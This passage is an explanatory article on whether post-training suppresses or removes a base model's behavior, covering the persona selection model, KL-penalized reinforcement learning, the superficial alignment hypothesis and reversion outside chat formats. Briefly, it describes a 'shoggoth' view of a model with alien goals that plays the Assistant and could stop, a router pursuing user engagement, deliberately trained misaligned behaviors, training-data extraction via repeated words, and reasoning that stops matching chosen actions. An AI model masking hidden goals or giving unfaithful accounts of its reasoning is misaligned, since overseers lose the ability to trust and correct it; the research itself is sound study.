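# Does post-training suppress a base model's behavior or remove it?

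## What it means to suppress or remove a base model's behavior

Large language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, go through two phases of training. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict how text continues, using a very large collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. The result is a *base model*. In *post-training*, the developer trains the base model further to act as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Post-trained models sometimes fall back into behavior typical of the base model. One explanation is that post-training leaves the pretrained model mostly intact and blocks its old behavior. Another is that post-training changes the model deeply enough to remove the old behavior, and that each lapse has some narrower cause. The difference matters in practice because developers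 instill much of a model's safety behavior during post-training, and users often fine-tune open models again after release.

### From text predictor to assistant

A base model continues a document with likely text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly writes "George W. Bush". Pretraining did not train it to stop after the answer, so it continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar for 2009.

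Prediction of this kind takes competence. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model cannot continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some grasp of multiplication, or continue a forum thread without some understanding of the people in it. A base model can also serve as a crude assistant. The user writes a document as a dialogue, perhaps with several sample conversations at the top (Askell and colleagues used fourteen in 2021), and the model fills in the assistant's next turn. The model is still only predicting text, but the prompt has made a helpful reply the likely continuation.

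Post-training makes that behavior the default. Lambert divides post-training into three methods. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns the format of a reply and the basics of following instructions by imitating example answers. Preference tuning shifts the model toward the answers that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores the model's answers with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. In reinforcement learning generally, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

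Developers usually wrap post-training conversations in a *chat template*, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. The model therefore learns to act as an assistant almost entirely within this format. The same tokens surround a user's message when the model is deployed.

*Reversion* happens when a post-trained model produces behavior typical of its base model, either during use or after further training. For example, Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use to mark where text will be inserted. The model wrote many lines of Python, apparently continuing a script that calls Anthropic's API, whereas a helpful person would have asked what the user meant.

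### The two readings, and one between them

On the *suppression reading*, post-training controls when the pretrained distribution is expressed but leaves it mostly intact. This distribution is the set of probabilities that the base model gives to all possible continuations of a text. On the *removal reading*, post-training reshapes the distribution, so the old behavior is no longer there to uncover. The Python script fits both readings. It could be the base model's behavior reappearing, or it could reflect a gap in post-training, which may never have touched that input because few training conversations consist of a bare placeholder.

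A fall in some behavior is just as ambiguous. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, list five things that could lie behind it. Training may have removed the mechanism, built a competing one, rotated the internal representation that supports the behavior, steered the model away from the states in which the mechanism is active, or weakened the path from those states to the output. They approximate the probability that a model shows a behavior on input *x* as

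p(x) ≈ σ(β · [z(x) + τ]), with z(x) = Uᵀφ(x).

Here φ(x) is the model's internal state, U picks out the few directions in that state that matter for the behavior, and z(x) is the input's position along those directions. The weights β set how strongly each direction counts toward the output, τ is a threshold, and σ converts the result into a probability. If training suppresses the behavior, U stays the same, but training keeps the model out of the relevant states or moves the threshold. Removal would have to change U, but a change in U doesn't prove removal, because a rotation also changes U without deleting anything.

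The formula allows an intermediate possibility, in which the representations stay but the *readout* changes, meaning how the model turns those representations into an output. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) borrows a framework from the psychology of judgment that has two lenses in series. The first lens encodes the cues in a text into an internal representation, and the second turns that representation into an answer. A researcher can examine the first lens by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations and comparing its accuracy with that of the model's own answers. If the probe does well and the answers do badly, the information is present but the model is either not using it or using it in reverse. The *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that post-training mainly teaches format and style, predicts that the first lens survives. A change to the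 second lens may not count as suppression, because the model could keep the representations that the old behavior relied on without keeping the behavior itself.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, make these possibilities measurable by putting three separate questions to any piece of information that the base model encodes:

- Can a linear probe still recover it from the post-trained model?
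- Does the model's decision still change when an experimenter changes only that information?
- What share of the variation in the model's activations does it take up?

If recovery fails, post-training has *erased* the information. If recovery succeeds but the decision no longer depends on the information, post-training has *rerouted* the decision around it. If the information is still recoverable and still used, but accounts for a smaller share of the variation, post-training has *rescaled* it. Shrinkage alone is not evidence of removal, because a network can compute exactly the same function with a very different spread of activations. This can happen when the activations *x* at some layer are multiplied by an invertible matrix G and the rest of the network undoes the change with G⁻¹.

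Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular data, offers a demanding standard for calling a behavior "removed". The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes three levels of unlearning. At the first, the model only stops producing certain outputs under ordinary prompts. At the second, the data has less influence on the model's internal representations. At the third, the model is equivalent to one that never trained on the data. Another survey, *SoK* (2025), observes that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee, and that many methods only block the output. No assistant could reach the third level with respect to its pretraining, because it needs most of what pretraining taught it.

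A weaker standard is more useful here. If post-training suppressed a behavior, a small change (another prompt format, a minor edit to the weights, a short stretch of training) should bring it back in roughly its old form and across roughly its old range. If post-training removed the behavior, bringing it back should take about as much training as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of how small networks suppress one output, suggests including inputs in which the target is absent, stating which parameters are free to change during relearning, and separating a signal's strength from its ability to tell cases apart, since a very faint signal can still rank every case correctly. The study does not claim that language models follow the same dynamics.

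There may be no single answer for a whole model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence separately. This makes sense because a base model holds many facts that post-training has no reason to disturb, but has had much less practice with an assistant's refusals. For refusal, the main question may therefore be what post-training added. Style and character differ again, because a base model can write in many voices and post-training favors one of them.

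The training method could matter as much as the behavior. SFT trains the model to imitate text that someone else chose. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Li and colleagues argue that, with this penalty, the starting model's preferences among equally rewarded answers should survive, whereas under SFT those preferences depend on whoever wrote the examples.

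### The persona selection model

The best-known recent account of what post-training does to a base model is the persona selection model, published by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in February 2026. They credit the underlying idea to earlier writers. According to this model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or *personas*, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the set of traits, values and habits of style that stays constant across one speaker's documents.

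The forum version of the post, *the persona selection model*, sets the claim out step by step. Pretraining yields a distribution over personas, which contains various hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example then works as evidence. For an input *x*, a target answer *y* and a hypothesis *h* about the Assistant's character, the update resembles Bayes' rule:

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) · P(y | x, h).

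If training rewards patient and accurate answers, patient and accurate versions of the Assistant become more likely and careless ones less likely. The trained model still has a distribution over these versions, so the context of a conversation can shift it again. One can predict what the system will do by asking what this Assistant would do.

Interpreted literally, this account implies that post-training suppresses the other characters rather than removing them. They become less likely, but enough contrary evidence in a prompt could bring one back. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary for general readers, describes post-training as refining the Assistant but "not fundamentally changing its nature". Minder and colleagues see this as a reason for worry, because values that arrive only in post-training may be "a thin overlay". Marks, Lindsey and Olah claim less than the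 literal interpretation suggests. They accept that post-training teaches new abilities, such as the syntax for calling software tools, and they do not claim that a model always stays in character.

They also leave open how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant persona explains, and lay out a range of views:

- **Operating system, strict form.** The post-trained model is still purely a predictor of text. Training has changed the character that it simulates and has added no goals of its own. This follows if fine-tuning amounts to conditioning a probability distribution on new evidence, an assumption that Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong.
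- **Operating system, relaxed form.** Post-training also adds light machinery around the simulation, for instance a filter that screens out sexual content whichever character is speaking.
- **Router.** Post-training builds a simple mechanism that chooses among personas. In a model trained to hold users' attention, the mechanism might estimate how bored the user is and switch characters when the estimate gets high. No single character has the goal of keeping the user engaged, but the system pursues it anyway.
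- **Shoggoth.** The name comes from a fictional monster that, in a popular drawing, wears a friendly mask. On this view the language model is itself an agent with possibly alien goals. It plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop.

Two other variants place something like a persona behind the Assistant, either another character who is playing the Assistant or a storyline that leads the Assistant to behave in unwanted ways.

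This range is about agency, and it does not neatly match the distinction between suppression and removal. A filter over an unchanged predictor is the clearest case of suppression. But training could change a model's predictions enough to remove the base model's behavior, while leaving the model a pure predictor with no goals of its own. A new agent could arise whether or not the base model's distribution stayed intact.

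Marks and colleagues are uncertain which view is right, and they do not settle exactly what a persona is or which kinds of learning their account rules out. They say it is very poorly understood how far post-training only draws out abilities the base model already had. They also do not know whether their account will hold as post-training grows. Their impression was that it had not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training expanded a great deal, but they find it plausible that it will become one.

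### Six tests

Researchers have used six kinds of test that bear on whether post-training suppresses or removes a base model's behavior. The simplest is to prompt the model without the chat template. *As a Language Model* (2026) defends comparing results with and without the template as a way to separate what is in the weights from the format of deployment. But post-training covered plain text least, so base-like output there does not by itself show that a gate suppresses the base model's behavior when the template is present.

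Two tests compare the internals of the base and post-trained models. One uses the *weight delta*, the post-trained model's weights minus the base model's. The other checks whether *features* found in the base model, which are directions in its activations that track recognizable concepts, still describe the post-trained model.

A fourth test moves or disables parts of a model. *Representational Inertia* (2026) uses it to check whether a fine-tuned model can process its base model's activations and start acting like the base model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) takes image classifiers that have unlearned a class, restores the original model's features for that class, and counts recovered accuracy as a sign of suppression. But the transplant supplies the missing information, so recovery shows that the later layers can still use that information, not that the altered network still held it.

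The last two tests involve more training. *Relearning speed* is the amount of training needed to bring a lost behavior back to a set level. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) uses the term "rebound" for a quick return toward the pretraining distribution. Relearning speed means little without a control model that never had the behavior, because some behaviors are easy to teach any model. In training for recovery, the developer starts the model partway into the unwanted behavior and rewards it for getting out. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, do this with misbehavior they deliberately trained into models, so their results apply to base-model behavior only by analogy. They score immediate success separately from *durability*, which is how well the change survives further training.

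The predictions below are tendencies, and each applies to one behavior at a time.

| Test | Suppression reading | Representation stays, readout changes | Removal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior outside the chat format | Base-like text returns across many topics | Old answers return only where the new readout depends on the template | Assistant traits persist; base-like text appears in isolated gaps |
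| Weight deltas | Small, or confined to a few directions | Concentrated where information passes to the answer | Large and widespread |
| Feature transfer | Base features fit and keep their effects | Base features fit, but their effects on output differ | Features behind the behavior fit poorly or are missing |
| Swapping parts | Disabling a small part restores the behavior | Restoring the base model's readout brings the behavior back | Only replacing much of the model brings it back |
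| Relearning speed | Much faster than in a control model | Fast even if only the readout can change | About as slow as in a control model |
| Training for recovery | Works on trained cases, then fades under further training | Corrects answers while representations barely move | Closes the gap, extends to new triggers and lasts |

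## Theory of post-training as reweighting the pretrained distribution

Some mathematics supports the view that post-training suppresses a base model's behavior rather than removing it. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, an exact formula gives the optimal model, and the starting model's distribution is a factor in it. Real training may never reach that optimum, and the formula does not cover supervised fine-tuning. But it shows how a pretrained distribution could remain intact as a factor even when the behavior it produced no longer appears in the model's outputs.

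### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to a response *y*, and r(y) the reward for that response. Training looks for a new distribution q that earns a high average reward without drifting too far from p₀. The usual measure of drift is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(q ‖ p₀) = Σ q(y) log[q(y) / p₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as q moves probability onto responses that were unlikely under p₀. The full objective is

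J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q ‖ p₀),

and the number β sets how much reward a given amount of drift has to earn.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the best q puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or shares it among several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and milder versions show up in practice as repetitive, less varied text.

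To find the best q with the penalty in place, add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero:

r(y) − β(log[q(y) / p₀(y)] + 1) − λ = 0.

Solving for q(y) gives p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) times a factor that is the same for every response. All that factor does is make the probabilities add up to 1, so call it 1/Z:

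q*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this back into the objective gives J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*). Since Z does not depend on q, the objective is highest exactly when q equals q*.

So the new probability is the old one times a factor that depends only on the reward. A response with zero probability under p₀ stays at zero whatever its reward, and a response that had any probability at all keeps some. For two responses *a* and *b*,

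log[q*(a) / q*(b)] = log[p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / β.

If *a* and *b* earn the same reward, the last term vanishes and the ratio between them is exactly what it was before training.

Suppose, for example, that a base model receives a user's question and does one of three things. It continues the text as a document, writes an unhelpful reply or gives a helpful answer, and only the helpful answer earns a reward. (Most pipelines run SFT first, so p₀ would be the fine-tuned model. The example skips that step.)

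| Response | Base model | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.2 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the document | 0.60 | 0 | 3.8% | 1.2 in 100 million |
| Unhelpful reply | 0.30 | 0 | 1.9% | 0.6 in 100 million |
| Helpful answer | 0.10 | 1 | 94.3% | Nearly 100% |

At β = 0.2, the helpful answer's weight is multiplied by exp(5), or about 148, and rises from 0.10 to 14.8, while the other two have a combined weight of 0.90. At β = 0.05, the factor is exp(20), or about 485 million. The helpful answer outweighs document continuation when β is below 1/ln 6, or roughly 0.56.

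With β = 0.2, about one response in 17 is still of an old kind, so anyone who uses the model for an afternoon will see one. With β = 0.05, a user would have to draw about 54 million responses, on average, to see one. In both cases, document continuation remains exactly twice as likely as an unhelpful reply. Someone who knew the rewards and could read the model's probabilities could divide out exp(r/β) and recover the full base distribution. The pretrained distribution is therefore intact at both settings, but at β = 0.05 nobody could recover it by sampling.

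The behavior is easier to elicit for someone who can write the opening words of the response. Suppose those words occur only in document continuations, all of which earn a reward of 0. The reward factor is the same for every way of completing the response, so it cancels, and the optimal model continues with exactly the base model's probabilities. A behavior with a probability of one in 100 million when the model writes the whole response can therefore be the default once the first few words are supplied.

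### Evidence, conditioning and filters

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) acts as the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. An appendix makes this exact with a yes-or-no variable, which works like a test that a response passes with probability exp(r(y)). This requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting 1 from all three rewards in the example meets that requirement without changing the optimum, because Z changes by the same factor. With the rewards divided by β = 0.2, a helpful answer always passes, and either of the others passes with probability exp(−5), or 0.7%. Among responses that pass, the helpful answer makes up 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0067), which is 94% again. A smaller β makes the test stricter by lowering the other answers' chance of passing.

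A further claim is that fine-tuning *is* conditioning, meaning that the trained model amounts to the base model plus a piece of new information. The persona selection model relies on this idea. The derivation supports it less than it might seem to, because the objective sums reward and drift only over the prompts in the training set. If fine-tuning is conditioning, a model that has "learned" that it is speaking as a patient, accurate assistant should also act like one on unfamiliar prompts. But that is a hypothesis about how neural networks generalize, and it does not follow from the formula.

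Textbook conditioning also goes further than suppression and can remove a behavior entirely. Korbak and colleagues consider a dialogue system that must never curse. Its target distribution multiplies p₀ by zero for any text that contains a curse word and by one for everything else, so cursing has a probability of exactly zero and all other texts keep their relative probabilities. If a developer ruled out only the unhelpful reply in the example, document continuation would rise to 86% and the helpful answer to 14%. A single step can therefore remove one behavior permanently and keep the other two in their original ratio.

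*Rejection sampling* can reach the same target without any training. A program draws responses from the base model and discards the unacceptable ones. Korbak and colleagues treat this and KL-penalized reinforcement learning as two ways to approximate one posterior. A filter that kept every helpful answer and 0.7% of the rest would reproduce the β = 0.2 column of the table exactly. An optimally trained model would therefore give the same outputs at the same rates as an unmodified base model behind that filter, and no amount of sampling on that prompt could distinguish them. The filter clearly suppresses behavior, because the base model itself is unchanged. Tests of the trained model's weights and activations are needed to determine whether it does something similar internally.

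### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues reached a similar view by experiment, finding that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. Their version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, includes the point about format and also holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training".

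Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis objected that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or a "subdistribution of formats", so supporters could cite evidence as different as training on few examples, changing few parameters, or using a clever prompt with no training. The hypothesis also seemed to predict that a little fine-tuning would exhaust the gains if the capability was already there. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert found instead that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. Chen and colleagues (2025) defined knowledge as superficial if a model could produce it after retraining only its last linear layer, and found that mathematical reasoning required more retraining than that.

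Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply by redefining the hypothesis in terms of program length. Let T be a task and δ a level of performance. The complexity of the task, given a model with weights θ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that can use the model and score at least δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

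The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but would need a very long one from scratch. This also answers the objection about data. A model may need few bits to reach 70% and many more to reach 90%, so the hypothesis has to specify a level of performance.

No algorithm can compute the shortest program, so the measurements are upper bounds on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues build programs that contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples for fine-tuning the model, or a small set of extra weights. They keep the highest-scoring program at each length. Prompts score highest at the shortest lengths, training examples at middle lengths, and extra weights at the longest. Chen's method of retraining the last layer gives neither short programs nor high scores, which suggests that it was a poor test of what the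 pretrained model contained.

The experiments used the open models SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo3, in 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions. The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The best scores on following checkable instructions required larger programs, of a little over a megabyte.

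Comparing checkpoints shows what each stage of training contributed. The best program for a randomly initialized Olmo3 7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K, and the best for the pretrained version scored 67.6%. But the pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach that score, and pretrained SmolLM3 kept improving until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training also raised the best achievable score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the drop in program length as the sense in which post-training surfaces pretrained knowledge. They add that both models had seen training data for GSM8K and for the instruction task during post-training, which could explain part of the drop.

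These results make it plausible that post-training has little to add. They are weaker evidence about what it removes, because the program that turns the base model into the assistant can be short even if the program that reverses the change is long. For example, a program that sets every weight to zero is only a few bytes long, but it destroys everything the model has learned. To test the suppression reading with this method, someone would have to measure the shortest program that restores the base model's behavior from the post-trained weights.

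### Eliciting a capability or creating one

The formal hypothesis measures how much it takes to reach a behavior. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask whether the behavior was already reachable before post-training. They rewrite the objective as a free energy, which in physics is energy minus temperature times entropy. A response's energy is its negative reward, closeness to p₀ replaces entropy, and β is the temperature. The distribution stays broad and near p₀ at high temperature and concentrates on the highest-reward responses at low temperature. The optimum is still q*.

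The rewriting lets Li and Liu bring SFT into the picture, though at a price. SFT fits the model to the distribution of the demonstrations, p_demo, and p₀ appears nowhere in that objective. If demonstrators gave helpful answers 92% of the time, unhelpful ones 6% and document continuations 2%, a model that fitted them perfectly would have turned the old 2:1 ratio into 1:3. To describe this as reweighting, Li and Liu work backward and ask which energy would have produced p_demo:

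E(y) = −β log[p_demo(y) / p₀(y)].

But one can write almost any distribution as a reweighting of almost any other in this way. Li and Liu caution that practical SFT never constructs such an energy. The reweighting formula predicts ratios under KL-penalized reinforcement learning, but for SFT it is only a description. That description fails when the demonstrations contain something to which p₀ gives no probability, because the energy then diverges.

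The final step of a language model assigns some probability to nearly every string of tokens, so nearly every string is in the model's support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability. Li and Liu therefore use *accessible support* instead, which is the set of behaviors a model can practically produce within some budget of sampling, search and training. They call post-training *elicitation* if it makes behaviors in this set more reliable, and *creation* if it changes the set.

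One account sorts behaviors into four groups by how readily the base model produces them. Behaviors in basins already appear regularly, and post-training stabilizes them. Much instruction-following and formatting may be of this type. Behaviors in a tail rarely appear in a single attempt but turn up among many. Reinforcement learning can make such a behavior common quite suddenly, because its odds depend exponentially on the reward gap divided by β, and the jump in benchmark scores is easy to mistake for a new ability. Behaviors behind a barrier require a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, such as a long proof or a task with many tool calls. Reward alone seldom produces them, so training also needs search, rewards for partial progress or outside tools. Behaviors in the last group have no support in the base model and require new information.

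Whether a method is called SFT or reinforcement learning does not determine whether it expands a model's accessible support. SFT on solutions from a stronger model can carry a weaker one past a barrier, while reinforcement learning that stays near its starting point may only enlarge a tail. Accessible support can also shrink, which Li and Liu do not discuss at length. In the worked example, reweighting alone moves document continuation from a basin to a tail at β = 0.2 and out of practical reach at β = 0.05. On this view, suppression gradually becomes removal as the old behavior becomes too rare to find within the available budget.

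Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to put a number on the difference between eliciting and teaching. Their measure, *excess description length* (EDL), is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

Here ℓ is the model's loss on each of *n* training examples just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new ones. The sum is the number of bits a sender would need to transmit the answers to a receiver who trains an identical copy of the model along the way. Subtracting the loss that remains after training leaves the information that the model absorbed and can use elsewhere. Random labels give an EDL near zero, because nothing about them generalizes. Learning the answer format causes a brief burst at the start of training, which Donoway and colleagues distinguish from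 acquiring the capability.

*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that, by this measure, eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance, and that a few bits from a single example are often enough to elicit much of what a model can do. In its controlled experiments, this pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap.

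However, needing little training to produce a behavior does not prove that the behavior was once present and then hidden. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models without scoring them on positions where the king was in check. When they put those positions back, the models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the training data they would have needed from scratch, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting a warm-up phase. Learning a made-up rule of equal difficulty, with the move labels shuffled, took 2.4 to 16 times as much data. Other models trained only on games with no checks. At the first check of a new game, they ranked the move that was played first among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, against 68% to 71% for fully trained models. Most of the skill had come from learning the rest of chess. A language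 model might likewise learn a behavior with little training because it already has the component skills, even if it never had the behavior itself.

### Post-training with nothing underneath

If post-training only draws out what a model learned in pretraining, a model with no pretraining should gain nothing from it. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) tested this prediction in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, using the architecture of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, at four sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned two versions of each on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions in either math or programming. One started from the released base model, which had been trained on 18 trillion tokens, and the other from random weights. A third version first had a brief general pretraining on 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what the base model had.

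The scores below are the percentages of problems that the 14-billion-parameter models solved in one attempt. The base model's relaxed score uses looser rules to find the final answer in its output.

| Benchmark | Base model, strict (relaxed) | SFT from random weights | SFT after brief pretraining | SFT after full pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13.6 (56.5) | 79.2 | 88.0 | 92.5 |
| Competition math | 0.7 (4.3) | 29.0 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
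| LiveCodeBench V5 | 5.8 (8.8) | 51.0 | 53.9 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench V6 | 6.1 (8.6) | 48.5 | 52.0 | 57.8 |

The models that had never been trained on ordinary text solved about half of the competitive programming problems and produced coherent chains of reasoning. They trailed the fully pretrained models by 8 to 20 points across sizes. Brief pretraining on 10 billion tokens closed between 25% and 84% of that gap in most configurations. Because those tokens included no dedicated math or code, Hassid and colleagues suspect that they helped mainly by providing better starting weights and a basic command of language.

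This is hard to reconcile with the broad form of the superficial alignment hypothesis. SFT on this scale can teach a demanding ability where there was no pretrained distribution to reweight, so an assistant's skill is not by itself evidence that it draws on the base model. The experiment used far more data than the 1,000 examples of 2023, though, and both findings could be right at their own scale. The relaxed scores also give the older view some support. On MATH-500, the base model's score rises from 13.6% to 56.5% when only the evaluator's method of reading answers changes, so much of SFT's apparent gain on that benchmark is format. On competition math and code, relaxed scoring barely changes the base model's score.

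Hassid and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only math and code, which require little knowledge of the world. Models trained on math did poorly on code, and vice versa, even with full pretraining. They left out reinforcement learning, which has nothing to reward until a model can produce some correct answers. Their design also cannot show what happened to the pretrained distribution in the models that started with one. It shows that post-training can build a capability, but when training starts from an actual base model, it may take an easier path instead.

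Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces made of possible continuations of the game, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. The model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution. Because a puzzle has a single best move at each step, the researchers could track that move's probability through training.

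On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly amplified correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes made nearly absent correct moves more likely, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. The share of puzzles solved in one attempt rose throughout, while the share solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed almost flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining was often the better way to raise the 16-attempt share.

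Shen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen existing preferences. That conclusion is compatible with reweighting, because a "nearly absent" move still has some probability, and an exponential factor can raise it above that of a common move. The flat 16-attempt scores also fit reweighting. They suggest that training did more to raise the odds of solutions the model could already find in a handful of tries than to expand the set of puzzles it could solve. A model's pretraining loss also predicted its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained for longer improved faster. The same held for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

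Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also affects the result. In another chess study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, models fine-tuned to predict the best move directly became the strongest players after reinforcement learning, but their written reasoning stopped matching the moves they chose. Training on sequences of several moves gave comparable strength and kept the reasoning faithful. The reference distribution in q* is the model that reinforcement learning starts from, and here supervised fine-tuning had already changed that distribution.

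### Why training can miss the optimum

The formula for q* assumes that training can produce any distribution. A real network can represent only some distributions, and Korbak and colleagues note that q* may not be one of them. In that case, training produces the closest distribution that the network can represent. The network also uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that improves one answer can change the probabilities of responses to an unrelated question.

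Sampling is a more serious obstacle, because training cannot reward a response that the model never produces. Suppose a helpful answer starts with a probability of one in a billion, with the same rewards as before and β = 0.05. Its probability at the optimum would be about 33%, but in practice the model would almost certainly never produce it during training. Li and Liu's distinction between tails and barriers is largely about this problem, and they do not assume that training reaches equilibrium.

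The same problem affects behaviors that training is suppressing. In the worked example, the penalty preserves the 2:1 ratio at the optimum. But once both behaviors are too rare to sample, a penalty estimated from samples no longer constrains their ratio, and updates made for other prompts can push it in either direction. Calculating the penalty over every possible next token helps, but only along the texts that the model actually writes. The guarantee that the old distribution stays intact is therefore weakest for the behaviors that training has suppressed most.

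Training also usually stops before the model reaches the optimum, q*. Most of the chess runs by Shen and colleagues covered only the early part of the learning curve, where each tenfold increase in computation improved performance by a roughly constant amount, and the researchers could not reliably estimate where the curve would level off. A model at that stage lies between p₀ and q*, and may retain more of the old behavior than q* would.

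Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from training a model to match it, and a lapse can come from either step. A perfectly trained model at β = 0.2 would still continue the document 3.8% of the time, because the penalty its developers chose sets that rate in the target distribution. At β = 0.05, the same rate would mean that training had fallen far short of the target. The two models' outputs would look alike, but lowering the penalty would fix only the first model. The second would need more or different training.

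## How released models behave outside the assistant format

When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, the model closed the quotation marks and some brackets. Instead of a poem, it then wrote the metadata of a Jupyter notebook (a file that mixes code with notes), including the Python version number. It had apparently treated the request as a line in a file and continued the file. In their experience this is typical, and the text post-trained models write outside a dialogue is very similar to what base models write.

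Such text can also appear inside the chat format. The bare "{prompt}" that led Claude Opus 4.5 to write Python is an example. Anthropic's format places a user's message between the labels "Human" and "Assistant", and scripts that call Anthropic's API may contain the same labels with {prompt} between them. The model's input was therefore also a plausible fragment of code. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that when a user asked an assistant to repeat a word such as "company" many times, the output could turn into text resembling pretraining data. Models are also known to drift away from the assistant's character over long conversations, and to write more like a base model after the first few tokens of an answer, since those tokens are where post-training changes the model most.

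Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 texts from 16 released models in the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. They used no chat template, and their 36 prompts had no subject, such as "Actually," or bare punctuation. The texts included fiction, Bible study, exam questions, law and cooking, and 123 subjects appeared at least 50 times each. When Kwon and Zou restored the template, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted.

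This range looks like a base model's, but post-training may have affected it. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open family, wrote about programming or math in more than half of its texts. In one, it proposed an approach to a contest problem, considered an alternative and drew up a plan, which resembles a reasoning model's working more than an ordinary web page. About 7% of all the texts got stuck repeating a phrase. Among these, stock expressions such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's texts and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's, but in only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Kwon and Zou also counted "Best regards", which ends many ordinary emails. They did not run the matching base models, so they cannot separate what each family learned in pretraining from what it learned later.

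*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that prompting open models with the chat template yields text resembling post-training examples. But related models can still be recognized from their outputs when the template is used. The method in *LLM DNA* (2025) does this with over 90% accuracy, and dropping the template improved its accuracy by only 1% to 3%.

### The coin-flip test

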